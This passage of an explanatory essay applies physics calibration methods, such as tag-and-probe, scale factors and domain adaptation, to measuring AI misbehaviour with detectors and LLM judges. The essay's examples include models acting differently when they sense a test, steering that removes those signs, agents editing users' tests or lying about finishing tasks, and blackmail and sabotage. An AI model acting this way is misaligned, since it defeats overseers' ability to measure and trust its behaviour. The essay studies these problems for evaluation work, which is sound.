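Real replies also differ from the synthetic ones in style, so the developers may want to use adversarial adaptation. If they align the features completely and the detector remains perfect on the synthetic cases, it will flag 5,000 of the 10,000 real replies, including at least 4,900 honest ones.

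Suppose the detector, without adaptation, catches 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones in both domains. It then flags 95 deceptive replies and 495 honest ones, so only 16% of its flags are correct. The developers can improve that share by raising the threshold or correcting the probabilities for the true frequency, as with tau leptons and jets.

After complete alignment, this correction no longer works. It assumes that deceptive replies have the same features in both domains and that honest replies do too. Write $p_1$ and $p_0$ for the distributions of features for deceptive and honest replies. If both stay the same across domains and the overall distributions match as well, then

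$$\pi_s p_1+(1-\pi_s)p_0=\pi_t p_1+(1-\pi_t)p_0$$

which means that $(\pi_s-\pi_t)(p_1-p_0)=0$. Since the shares differ, $p_1$ and $p_0$ must be equal, and the features can't distinguish deception from honesty at all. A detector that still works on the synthetic cases must therefore represent some real replies differently from synthetic replies of the same kind.

Kharuk's separate adaptation set suggests a better approach. The developers could keep the balanced cases for learning the labels and give the domain classifier a different synthetic set, in which deception is as rare as in deployment. They would need to know that rate accurately. If they assume 2%, a detector that is perfect on the adaptation set flags 200 real replies, at least half of them honest. If they assume 0.5%, it flags 50 and misses at least half of the deceptive ones. Deceptive replies are so rare that these mistakes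 matter even though the bound on the total error is only 1 point in the first case and half a point in the second.

The developers could also align the two domains using only honest replies, for instance to routine requests whose answers people have checked. The share of deceptive replies is then zero in both domains, so there is no label shift. This would help remove differences in style and reduce false alarms, much as a control region does, but it wouldn't show whether real deception resembles the synthetic kind.

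### Suppressing a language model's signs of a test

Researchers can also try to remove a language model's internal signs that it is in a test. This resembles adversarial adaptation, with tests and real use as the two domains. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes one way to find and change these signs.

The researchers reused 16 pairs of prompts from Hua and colleagues (2025). In each pair, one prompt states that the model is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, the researchers averaged the difference between the activations for the two versions and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a direction $\hat v$ that points towards real use. They tested $\hat v$ by measuring how far along it the activations for other prompts lay. At the best layer of each of the six models, this measure separated real chats from questions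 in an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7. The chats and the questions also differ in topic and form, so the AUC alone doesn't prove that a model detected the test.

They then changed the activations $a$ while the model was writing, a technique called steering:

$$a\leftarrow a+\alpha\,m\,\hat v$$

Here $m$ is the typical size of the activations and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. With negative values of $\alpha$, which push towards "test", the models more often wrote that they were being evaluated. The average score from a judge model rose by 0.2 to 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Positive values didn't consistently lower the score, but at least 93.9% of replies already scored 0 without steering, so it had little room to fall. Strong steering sometimes made a model return nothing.

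Mathematically, steering and adversarial adaptation are different operations. Steering adds the same vector to every prompt, so if researchers applied it to tests and real chats alike, the two would remain just as far apart in that layer. It brings them closer only if researchers apply it to the tests alone. Subtracting each prompt's component along $\hat v$ would be more similar to adaptation, because it makes that component zero for every prompt:

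$$a\leftarrow a-(\hat v^{\top}a)\,\hat v$$

But even this removes only one direction, and other directions may contain the same information. In Kharuk's results, the domain classifier used in training ended up doing no better than chance, but a new one fitted to the same network reached 94%. A probe's failure to detect the signs of a test is therefore only weak evidence that they are gone.

Adversarial adaptation also has a label loss that protects useful features while training removes others. Steering has no such protection, so researchers need to check separately what else it changes. Label shift is the most worrying possibility, because safety tests contain far more harmful requests than ordinary use does. In the audit study described earlier, the judge model also tended to rate even real harmful conversations as less realistic. Suppose half the test prompts are harmful but only 5% of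 the real ones are. If the features for the two sets matched completely, a classifier using them to detect harmful prompts would have error rates on the two sets that added up to at least 45 percentage points. A model might then misbehave more in tests because it could no longer detect harm, rather than because it treated the setting as real.

The 16 pairs avoid much of this problem because the two versions in each pair differ in who the model is supposedly talking to, not in how harmful the request is. A direction computed from whole safety tests and ordinary chats would be much riskier. In either case, researchers could steer the model on real harmful requests and check whether it refuses less often. They could also repeat the experiment with random directions of the same size to see how much of any change comes from disturbing the model in general.

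*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measures what models write about being tested, not whether steering makes them misbehave more. What they wrote was almost unrelated to the internal signal. For individual prompts, the correlation between the two was below 0.19 in every model and layer, mostly no higher than for a random direction. So stopping a model from mentioning tests wouldn't show that its behaviour no longer depends on whether it is being tested.

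Kharuk's best networks still encoded which domain an event came from, but they estimated its energy correctly in both domains. The equivalent for alignment would be a model that can recognise a test and behaves the same way regardless. Developers could train for this by using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they contain signs of a test, and penalising any difference in the model's behaviour. They would still need to judge which behaviour is right, since a model that misbehaves equally in both settings would also avoid the penalty.

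## Calibrating with a small amount of real data

After adapting their tau network to real collisions, the CMS physicists still had to measure how well it worked on those collisions. A fairly small sample of real data is enough, provided they know what it contains. They normally leave the network unchanged and correct the simulation's predictions of how well it works.

### Tag-and-probe

*Development and performance of a transformer-based lepton isolation algorithm* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) describes a classifier for ATLAS, another large detector at the Large Hadron Collider. The classifier separates muons and electrons that come from the decay of a W or Z boson from those that arise inside jets. The collaboration trained the muon version on 75 million simulated muons.

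To find out what share of real muons from W and Z bosons the classifier accepts, physicists need a sample of real muons that they know are of this kind. They can't use the classifier to pick them, because then every muon in the sample would pass. The standard solution is tag-and-probe, with Z bosons that decay into two muons as the control region:

1. Find collisions in which one muon passes strict requirements. This muon is the tag.
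2. Look for a second muon which, combined with the tag, gives about the mass of a Z boson. This is the probe, and it is very likely genuine whatever the classifier makes of it.
3. Fit the distribution of the combined mass to subtract pairs that didn't come from a Z boson.
4. Count the share of the remaining probes that the classifier accepts. This is its efficiency, $\epsilon_{\text{data}}$.
5. Do the same with simulated collisions to get $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$, and divide.

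The result is the scale factor. If the classifier accepts 80% of muons in simulation and 76% in real data, then

$$\mathrm{SF}=\frac{\epsilon_{\text{data}}}{\epsilon_{\text{sim}}}=\frac{0.76}{0.80}=0.95$$

Physicists give each accepted simulated muon a weight of 0.95. If 800 of 1,000 simulated muons are accepted, they now count as 760. The 200 rejected muons each get a weight of 1.2, which keeps the total at 1,000. If an analysis requires two accepted muons, their weights multiply to about 0.90. A physicist who left out this correction might predict 100 events, see 90, and wrongly conclude that the process is 10% rarer than theory says.

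### The uncertainty of a scale factor

Suppose the scale factor is 0.95 ± 0.02. The prediction for two muons is then uncertain by about 4%, because the same error affects both. Physicists carry this into the analysis by treating the scale factor $s$ as an unknown in the final fit. If $n$ is the number of events observed, $S$ the signal predicted before correction, $B$ the background, and $\mu$ the true signal strength relative to theory, the fit maximises

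$$L(\mu,s)=\mathrm{Poisson}(n\mid \mu s^2 S+B)\times\mathrm{Normal}(s\mid 0.95,\,0.02)$$

The second term penalises values of $s$ far from the measured one. Each plausible value of $s$ allows a slightly different $\mu$, so the error bar on $\mu$ grows. In *Measurement of boosted Higgs bosons* (2024), a CMS analysis, the uncertainty of one such factor was among the largest systematic uncertainties.

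The factor's precision depends largely on how easily physicists can isolate a pure sample. *Search for new physics in triple boson production in proton-proton collisions* (2026) gives uncertainties of 1–2% for electrons and muons and 3–5% for taus. For energetic jets that contain two bottom quarks, the factors in *Improved results on Higgs boson pair production in the 4b final state* (2026) agree with 1, but with an uncertainty of 10–25%.

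More data doesn't always help. In the ATLAS measurement, the total uncertainty is about 10% for muons and electrons at the lowest momenta and 2% at higher ones. The limited number of collisions contributes at most 0.3%, and nearly all of the total comes from a disagreement between two simulators about the particles surrounding the muon or electron.

### Using the factor outside the control region

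The method assumes that the ratio of real to simulated efficiency is the same in the control region as in the data that physicists want to analyse. The efficiencies themselves may differ, as long as the simulation reproduces the difference. For example, collisions that produce top quarks contain more jets than those that produce Z bosons, and the ATLAS classifier accepts a slightly smaller fraction of the muons in them.

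To make the assumption more plausible, physicists measure separate factors for different momenta and, where necessary, directions. ATLAS also measured them for each year, because they vary by a few percent from year to year. It then compared the classifier's scores in real and simulated top-quark events and found that the factors from Z decays still applied. *Precise test of lepton flavour universality in W-boson decays* (2024) avoids part of the problem by measuring efficiencies in both Z decays and top-quark events.

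Some particles have no good control region. For example, a fast-moving Higgs boson can decay into two bottom quarks that end up in a single wide jet, and nobody can collect a pure sample of these jets from real data. In *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025), the CMS Collaboration used proxies, mainly jets in which a gluon split into two bottom quarks. The proxies tend to contain extra radiation, so the physicists trained a second classifier to pick out the ones most like Higgs jets. They repeated the measurement with 81 versions of this selection, averaged the results and included the spread in the uncertainty. They also compared the result with those from two other methods that use largely independent data.

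Newer classifiers are better at telling Higgs jets from gluon jets, which makes good proxies harder to find. Physicists can instead vary the simulation's inputs within their uncertainties and see how much the classifier's efficiency changes. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* (2024) notes that this method is generally less precise, and it works only if the variations cover every difference between the simulation and real data.

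### Correcting 128 numbers at once

A scale factor corrects a classifier's acceptance rate. Correcting the features inside a network would be more useful, because many analyses could share the corrected features. Algren, Golling and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mind the Gap* with a network that represents each jet as 128 numbers.

Reweighting the simulated jets is a poor option with so many dimensions. If a simulated jet with features $x$ gets the weight $w(x)=p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, then $N$ jets carry only as much statistical information as $N/\rho$ unweighted ones, where

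$$\rho=\frac{\mathbb{E}_s[w^2]}{\mathbb{E}_s[w]^2}$$

If all 128 features are independent and normally distributed, and the simulation gets each average wrong by a fifth of a standard deviation, then $\rho=e^{128\times0.2^2}\approx167$, so a million simulated jets are worth about 6,000.

Algren and colleagues moved the jets instead of reweighting them. Their method, optimal transport, finds the map $T$ that turns the simulated distribution into the real one while changing the features as little as possible:

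$$\min_T\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s}\lVert x-T(x)\rVert^2\quad\text{such that } T(x)\text{ has distribution }p_t$$

This is the pairing that defines the Wasserstein distance with squared distances. Every jet keeps its full weight, and the method works even if the two distributions barely overlap.

The "real" jets in the test came from a second simulation, not from real collisions. In that simulation, the researchers blurred the particle tracks by an extra 10–30% and changed a setting in the theory. They corrected only ordinary quark and gluon jets and ignored any dependence on momentum.

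After the correction, the distributions of the network's final scores agreed much better. A newly trained domain classifier could still separate the corrected jets from the target jets almost perfectly using the 128 numbers, but not using the network's later layers. The researchers conclude that the remaining differences don't matter for classifying jets. That is reasonable for this network, but the point of correcting the features was to share them, and a new analysis that started from the 128 numbers might be sensitive to those differences.

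### Anchoring X-ray masses to weak lensing

Cosmologists use weak lensing to correct the bias in X-ray masses of galaxy clusters. They usually calculate these masses by assuming that the pressure of the hot gas alone balances gravity. Turbulence also supports the gas, so the resulting masses tend to be too low. Weak lensing depends on all the matter in the cluster, regardless of the state of the gas. But a single cluster's lensing mass is very uncertain, because background galaxies vary in shape and other matter along the line of sight adds its own distortion.

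That noise largely averages out over many clusters. For $N$ clusters with both an X-ray mass $M_X$ and a lensing mass $M_L$, the typical bias is

$$\hat b=\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{M_{X,i}}{M_{L,i}}\right)$$

If each lensing mass has an error of 30%, the average over 100 clusters is uncertain by about 3%. If $\hat b$ is 0.80, cosmologists divide every X-ray mass by 0.80, including the masses of clusters that have no lensing measurement. The corrected masses keep the low scatter of the X-ray method.

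The same procedure could correct a neural network. The semi-supervised network in the cluster study by Ntampaka and colleagues gave masses about 7% too low on IllustrisTNG. With 100 lensing masses, a 7% bias would be a little over two standard errors from zero. An error shared by all the lensing masses, such as one in the distances to the background galaxies, would not average out.

### Fine-tuning on observations

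Weather and climate scientists often fine-tune the model itself, meaning they continue training it on real data. Ham, Kim and Luo (2019) is a well-known early example that forecasts El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. Records contain too few El Niños to train a large network, so the researchers first trained one on climate simulations and then fine-tuned it on a reanalysis covering 1871 to 1973. Its forecasts for 1984 to 2017 had a correlation above 0.5 with observed temperatures up to 17 months ahead.

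Partio, Hieta and Laine (2026) do something similar for cloud cover over Scandinavia in *From Nowcasting to Forecasting*. They first trained their model, CloudCast v2, on a reanalysis covering 1984 to 2020 so that it learned how clouds develop. They then fine-tuned it on satellite data from 2020 to 2024, with much smaller training steps, and tested it on 2025. The satellite record is much shorter than the reanalysis and measures something slightly different. The reanalysis gives the fraction of sky that is cloudy, while the satellite product also depends on how opaque the clouds are.

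Over the next 12 hours, the new model's average error was 10% lower than the previous version's, which had trained on satellite data only. The previous version was still better for the first two hours. The new model also has a different design and receives forecasts of wind, temperature and humidity. The researchers didn't train it without the reanalysis, so it's unclear how much of the 10% comes from pretraining.

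Fine-tuning can fix errors that depend on the input in ways too complicated for a single correction factor. But the real examples used to fine-tune a model can't then give a fair measure of its errors. When there are very few real examples, it may be better to use them only to measure its errors.

### Correcting an automated judge

Developers often use a language model as a judge to count how frequently another model misbehaves, since people can't read millions of conversations. The judge makes mistakes, but developers can correct the count using a sample of conversations that people have also labelled.

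Let $q_1$ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of misbehaviour it flags, and $q_0$ its specificity, the share of acceptable conversations it leaves alone. In particle physics, $q_1$ would be the efficiency for the signal and $1-q_0$ the rate of false identifications. If the true rate of misbehaviour is $\theta$, the share of conversations that the judge flags is

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

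Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

This formula comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend it for language models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the judge flags 6% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{0.06+0.97-1}{0.97+0.80-1}=\frac{0.03}{0.77}\approx 3.9\%$$

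In 10,000 conversations, that means about 390 cases of misbehaviour, and the judge catches 312 of them. It also flags 288 of the 9,610 acceptable conversations, so nearly half of its 600 flags are false.

Lee and colleagues also derive the uncertainty. With $n$ judged conversations and human labels for $m_1$ cases of misbehaviour and $m_0$ acceptable conversations, the variance is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)\approx\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\hat\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\hat\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

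If people label 1,000 randomly chosen conversations in this example, about 39 will contain misbehaviour. The standard error of the 3.9% estimate is then 0.8 percentage points, mostly because of uncertainty about the specificity.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels differently. It takes the judge's average on all the conversations and adds its average error on the labelled ones, much as cosmologists use lensing to shift the X-ray masses. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight $\lambda$:

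$$\hat\theta=\bar y_{\text{lab}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $\bar y_{\text{lab}}$ is the misbehaviour rate according to the human labels, $\hat p_{\text{lab}}$ is the share of the same conversations that the judge flags, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share it flags overall. Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the original method, and $\lambda=0$ uses only the human labels. PPI++ chooses $\lambda$ to minimise the variance.

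The table applies these methods to the example. The last column shows the results if the developers choose the labelled conversations so that half contain misbehaviour.

| Method | Standard error with 1,000 random labels | Estimate with half-and-half labels (truth: 3.9%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.6 points | 50% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 0.8 points | 3.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.6 points | 14.5% |
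| PPI++ | 0.5 points | over 20% |

So with random labels, the sensitivity and specificity correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on a set of human votes between chatbot answers. But only this correction remains valid under label shift, because it depends on how the judge treats each kind of conversation, not on how common each kind is. This matters for alignment because developers will usually have to collect examples of misbehaviour on purpose to get enough of them.

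### Reusing a calibration for another model

The correction fails under conditional shift, where the judge's error rates change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which two judges graded answers to biology questions by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimates placed Gemma 33.0 points behind with one judge and 21.8 with the other. The raw verdicts also favoured Qwen, but only by 12.7 and 11.5 points, so the correction increased the error.

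Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. For one of them, $q_0+q_1-1$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. This quantity is the denominator of the correction, so a small value magnifies any calibration error. PPI++ with separate labels for each model at least found the right winner, though it put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model and checking whether it differs between them.

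A developer comparing a model before and after alignment training could make the same mistake. If training leaves the model misbehaving just as often but less openly, the judge will detect fewer cases. A rate corrected with the judge's sensitivity from before training would then fall, and the training would seem to have worked.

### What could serve as a control region for alignment

The simplest candidate is a random sample of real conversations that experts have labelled. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) built one in *Beyond Simulations*, a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. A judge model screened 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm risk, and clinicians did a blinded review of a random 600 of them. The clinicians found risk in six. The judge had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594.

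The specificity is therefore known well, at about 99%. The judge caught all 6 of the real cases, which is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 100%. In a batch of 10,000 conversations from December 2025, it flagged 224. The corrected rate is 1.4% if the sensitivity is 100% and 2.6% if it is 54%. Measuring a sensitivity of around 80% to within 8 points takes about 100 real cases, which at this rate would mean reviewing 10,000 conversations.

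This judge was also used to detect when users were at risk, which is much more common than misbehaviour by the chatbot. Ash offered crisis resources in all six cases, so the sample contains no failures to learn from. It shows only that failures probably occur in fewer than 0.5% of conversations. Calibration can also miss whole groups of users. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which recalibrates judges on human preferences, warns that its method may not protect groups absent from the calibration data.

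A method closer to tag-and-probe is possible when there is evidence besides the judge's opinion. Suppose users tell a coding agent not to change their tests. Comparing the files before and after shows whether it did, so this comparison can serve as the tag and the judge's verdict on the transcript as the probe. The tag must not favour cases that are easy for the judge. A file comparison finds subtle edits as well as blatant ones, but users would mostly complain about blatant ones, so using complaints as the tag would make the judge seem more sensitive than it is.

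Developers may have no real cases of blackmail or sabotage. They could use milder real misconduct as a proxy, such as an agent lying about having finished a task. Following CMS, they could measure the judge's sensitivity on several kinds of misconduct and include the spread in the uncertainty. They would be guessing that blackmail falls within that spread, whereas CMS can check in simulation how closely its proxies resemble Higgs jets.

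### When the sensitivity comes from synthetic cases

Without real cases, developers usually measure sensitivity on synthetic ones. Suppose the 80% sensitivity in the earlier example was measured on machine-written misbehaviour, and the judge catches only 40% of real misbehaviour because it is less obvious. The same 6% flag rate then implies a true rate of $0.03/0.37\approx 8.1\%$, about twice the reported 3.9%. Labelling more synthetic cases would shrink the error bar without moving the estimate closer to the truth.

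An error in specificity can do even more damage. If the real specificity were 94% instead of 97%, false alarms alone would explain all the flags, and the estimated rate would be zero. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Masoudi and two co-authors, 2026) gives an extreme example from testing a detector of attempts to get around a model's safety training. The detector separated these attempts from harmless synthetic conversations almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98. But with a threshold set on synthetic data, it flagged more than 90% of harmless real conversations.

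Specificity is much easier to measure properly, because harmless real conversations are plentiful. Knowing it also gives a lower limit on the true rate of misbehaviour, whatever the sensitivity. Since $q_1$ can't exceed 1, that rate must be at least $0.03/0.97\approx 3.1\%$ in the example.

To set an upper limit, people have to read conversations that the judge did not flag. If the judge's sensitivity is 80%, about 8 in every 1,000 unflagged conversations contain misbehaviour, but if it is 40%, about 52 do, so people could easily distinguish the two cases by reading 1,000. If misbehaviour occurs only once in a million conversations, they would almost certainly find none in either case.

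## Training on data generated by another learned model

Real misbehaviour is often too rare to collect, so developers have language models write examples of it. A learned generator like this produces examples that resemble the finite set it was trained on. Physicists' simulators have a firmer basis, such as the known physics and detector description that GEANT4 works from.

*Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) explains that when a law-based simulation is wrong, physicists can often trace the error to a particular approximation and improve the theory, but nothing inside a learned generator shows what it has missed. A text generator is even harder to check, because there is no basic theory of text to compare it with.

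Most synthetic data in alignment comes from language models, which are learned generators. Physicists now use learned generators too, mostly to imitate their own simulators. They can compare the imitation with the original simulator, so they have a clearer idea of what such data can add.

### Fast imitations of slow simulators

LHCb, another detector at the Large Hadron Collider, records about 100,000 collisions a second. According to *Jevons' Paradox and Fast Generative Simulation for HEP* (2026), physicists need ten times as many simulated collisions to keep the simulation's statistical error small. Simulating every particle's path through the detector is slow, so they train a surrogate, a faster model that imitates the full simulation.

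*The Critical Importance of Software for HEP* (2025) reports that ATLAS, CMS and LHCb use, or plan to use, fast simulation for a substantial fraction of their simulated collisions. Some fast simulation programs are learned models and others use simple formulas. In *Search for anomalies in vector-boson fusion production of the Higgs boson* (2026), ATLAS relied entirely on samples made with its fast simulation, AtlFast3, for the first time. AtlFast3 replaced GEANT4 only for the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy.

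A surrogate inherits the errors of the simulation it imitates. *A Surrogate Detector Model for the MINERvA Open Dataset* (2026) describes a surrogate for a neutrino experiment. The researchers trained four versions and used the spread between them as part of the uncertainty. They tested the surrogate against the original simulation but did not evaluate that simulation's errors, which all four versions would share.

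*Amplitude Surrogates for Multi-Jet Processes* (2025) proposes using the surrogate only where its own estimated error is below a set threshold, and running the full calculation everywhere else. An AI developer has no equivalent calculation of human behaviour, but could send cases above the threshold to people.

### From fast simulation to full simulation

Physicists also use fine-tuning to move a network from a fast simulation to a more accurate one. Schott and Flek tested this in *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics* (2026) on three tasks: separating two types of collision, telling quark jets from gluon jets, and estimating the energy carried away by undetected particles. They trained networks on a fast simulation of the ATLAS detector, then fine-tuned them on full simulations made with GEANT4. The fast simulation used formulas rather than a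 learned generator, and its collisions also came from simpler physics calculations.

The pretrained networks needed about half as much full-simulation data to match networks trained from scratch. In the two classification tasks, pretraining helped only when the researchers let every layer change. Networks with frozen early layers did worse than networks trained from scratch, because the frozen layers still suited the fast simulation. In the energy task, pretraining helped even with frozen layers.

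The researchers also trained two of the networks on an equal mixture of full ATLAS and CMS simulations, and tested them on ATLAS. Adding 5,000 CMS examples to 5,000 from ATLAS raised the jet classifier's AUC from 0.67 to 0.68. In the energy task, training on 10,000 ATLAS examples worked slightly better than training on the mixture.

This is encouraging for developers who train on many synthetic conversations and then on a few real ones. However, Schott and Flek's better data were also simulated, so the study did not measure transfer to real collisions.

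### Can generated data be worth more than the training data?

Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2020) found in *GANplifying Event Samples* that when a generator learns from 100 events and produces 10,000, the extra 9,900 can have value, even though it seems they shouldn't. The study used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce examples that a second network can't distinguish from the training data.

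The training data were 100 points drawn from a curve with two humps. The researchers divided the curve into 10, 20 or 50 intervals of equal probability and checked how accurately each sample reproduced the share of points in each. By this measure, 10,000 generated points were worth 150 to 500 true ones, with the largest gain for the narrowest intervals. If an unlimited generated sample is as accurate as $n_{\text{equiv}}$ true examples, the amplification factor is

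$$G=\frac{n_{\text{equiv}}}{n_{\text{train}}}$$

Matchev, Roman and Shyamsundar (2020), in *Uncertainties associated with GAN-generated datasets in high energy physics*, argue that generated data can't improve the best possible analysis, and a 2021 revision answers Butter and colleagues directly. Suppose physicists simulate events with a top-quark mass of 173 GeV, but the sample is small enough to fit 175 GeV equally well. A generator trained on it can produce millions of events, and they will be just as ambiguous. If $\theta$ is the mass, and $I$ measures how much a dataset reveals about it, then

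$$I(\theta;D_{\text{gen}})\le I(\theta;D_{\text{train}})$$

Training a generator is one way of analysing the training data, so it can't beat the best analysis of that data. It can improve a poorer analysis, such as counting points in intervals. But Matchev and colleagues object that physicists would need to know the size of the gain in advance, and Butter and colleagues measured it using the true curve, which is unknown in practice.

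### What the assumptions contribute

*Forecasting Generative Amplification* (Bahl, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked example that helps to reconcile the two positions. The training data are 1,000 points drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The generator is a normal distribution fitted to those points with its standard deviation fixed at 1, so only the mean has to be learned.

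About 19.1% of the true distribution lies between 0 and 0.5. Counting how many of the 1,000 points fall in that range estimates this share with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, while the fitted curve estimates it with a standard error of 0.15 percentage points. Matching that by counting would take about 70,000 points, so $G$ is 70. But for estimating the mean itself, the fitted curve is no better than the average of the original points, so $G$ is 1.

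The gain comes entirely from assuming the right shape. If the true standard deviation were 1.2, the share would be 16.2%, but the fitted curve would still give about 19.1%. That error is 20 times the stated uncertainty, and generating more points wouldn't reduce it.

Neural networks make weaker assumptions, mainly that the distribution is smooth, which helps more with fine detail than with overall quantities. *Calomplification* (2022) reports amplification factors above 50 for detailed features of simulated particle showers, but no improvement in quantities such as the mean. If the true distribution has a narrow peak but the training data contain too few examples to show it, a generator will probably smooth it away.

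Bahl and colleagues developed ways to estimate $G$ without the true distribution, partly answering Matchev and colleagues' objection. One method trains several generators and compares their disagreement with the statistical error expected from true samples of different sizes. For simulated top-quark pairs, $G$ was about 0.1 over all events for the two better networks, so however many events they generated, the output was worth only about a tenth of the training set. But in one range of high masses, $G$ was about 2 for the best network, and 5 to 10 for events with four extra jets. In the sparse outer region of an artificial dataset, $G$ fell below 1 in two dimensions and almost to 0 in four.

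Much larger gains are possible when a network has less to learn. *Generative Amplification with Surrogate Monte Carlo* (Bahl, Plehn and Revelli, 2026) trained a network on one smooth function, which gives the relative probability of different outcomes when a Z boson is produced with gluons, and took the rest from known physics. In a region containing only three of the million training events, the network was equivalent to 60,000 events by one measure and 8,000 by a stricter one, which are gains of about 20,000 and 2,670 times.

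Those factors somewhat overstate the benefit, because the network also learned from events outside the region and was given the function's exact value at each training event, not just the event's location. Matchev and colleagues explicitly exempt networks that learn from such values. The result supports giving a generator as narrow a task as possible. For instance, an alignment team could use real files and tool outputs and have a language model write only the user's messages.

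### What a language model can add

A language model draws on all the text it was trained on as well as the few examples in its prompt, so another model can learn a great deal from its synthetic documents. But it can't learn from them how a company's customers will react to a new agent if nothing in the training text, the prompt or the later selection of outputs depends on how those customers actually react. Generating a million conversations instead of a thousand would only measure the generator's prediction more precisely.

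Selecting among a model's outputs can add information if the selection draws on something outside the model. When developers run machine-written code and keep only what passes its tests, the new information comes from running the code. Asking the same model to pick the best answers is less useful, because its judgement is likely to share the mistakes in its answers. This is barely an issue for documents about Claude's constitution, because Anthropic decides what they should teach and they have no real distribution to match.

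### How a rare case disappears

The problem gets worse when each generator learns from the previous one's output. Rare cases disappear first and the data become less varied, which researchers call model collapse. This happens even if every generator perfectly copies the frequencies in its training data.

Suppose 3 of 1,000 real conversations contain a user who gives a false name to get someone else's records. A generator that only copies the frequencies in its training data produces this case 0.3% of the time. If it writes 1,000 new conversations, the chance that none contains the case is $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. If exactly one does, a second generator trained on those conversations produces the case 0.1% of the time, and the chance that its own 1,000 conversations contain none is 37%. Once a training set has no examples of the case, generators of this kind can't produce it again.

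The average frequency of a rare case across many chains of generators doesn't fall, because the case disappears from some chains and becomes more common than in reality in others. But a developer has only one chain, and the chance that the case has disappeared from it grows with each round of training.

The usual reply is that developers don't throw old data away. If they keep the real conversations and add each generated set to them, the three examples can never vanish from the training data. Keeping old data also limits the random error in an average, such as the mean length of a user's message. Assume every set has $n$ examples, with a variance of 1 for the quantity averaged. If each set replaces the last, every round adds another $1/n$ to the variance of the estimate. If each model trains on all the sets so far, the set numbered $k$ adds only $1/(k^2n)$, so after $t$ sets the variance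 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\frac{1}{k^2}\;<\;\frac{\pi^2}{6n}\approx\frac{1.64}{n}$$

The standard error therefore never exceeds that of the real data alone by more than 28%. The table gives the errors under the two policies as multiples of this real-data error.

| Generated sets so far | Chance the rare case is gone, old data replaced | Error in an average, old data replaced | Error in an average, old data kept |
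|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 60% | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Keeping old data doesn't reduce the error below that of the real data, in line with the argument of Matchev and colleagues. It also gives less protection against a generator that systematically avoids unusual text. Suppose each generator produces the rare case at only 80% of the rate in its training data. After ten rounds, the expected rate is 11% of the original if each set replaces the last, and 66% if the developers keep everything. Even then, the rate keeps falling, because the real conversations are a shrinking share of the total.

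Keeping the share of real data fixed solves that problem. If half of every training set is real, the rate levels off at 83% of the original. Developers should therefore ask what fraction of the data is real, not just whether any of it is.

### Simulated users

Variety can disappear even without repeated training. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, Wu and Khatua describe a month at Stanford trying to build a simulated user with synthetic data. They asked a language model to respond to Reddit posts, including one about whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives. The model gave a balanced answer to a simple prompt. A more careful prompt got it to take a side, but its reasons were nearly the same every time. Real users also mocked the post, responded emotionally, or discussed why Reddit was becoming political.

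The researchers then trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement-learning method and amount of computing. The reward measured how close in meaning a generated response was to the reference response. It rose steadily on the synthetic data but barely moved on the real data. Someone who saw only the synthetic run could easily have concluded that the method worked.

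That is a good warning about synthetic benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how well synthetic training transfers, because Wu and Khatua report no test of the synthetic-trained model on real responses. The reward may also be a poor fit for real users. If one person would mock a post and another would agree with it, no single response can closely match both, so even a good simulator would get a fairly low score. A better test would generate many responses to each post and compare their variety with that of the real responses.

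Wu and Khatua also used a third model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate how probable each response was, word by word. Responses from GPT-4o-mini, which a different company developed, were about as predictable to Qwen as its own. Real responses covered a much wider and less probable range. Wu and Khatua suggest that different language models are converging on similar representations of the world. A simpler explanation would be that developers train them on similar text and reward the same helpful tone. Either way, switching to another company's model to generate data may add less variety than it seems to.

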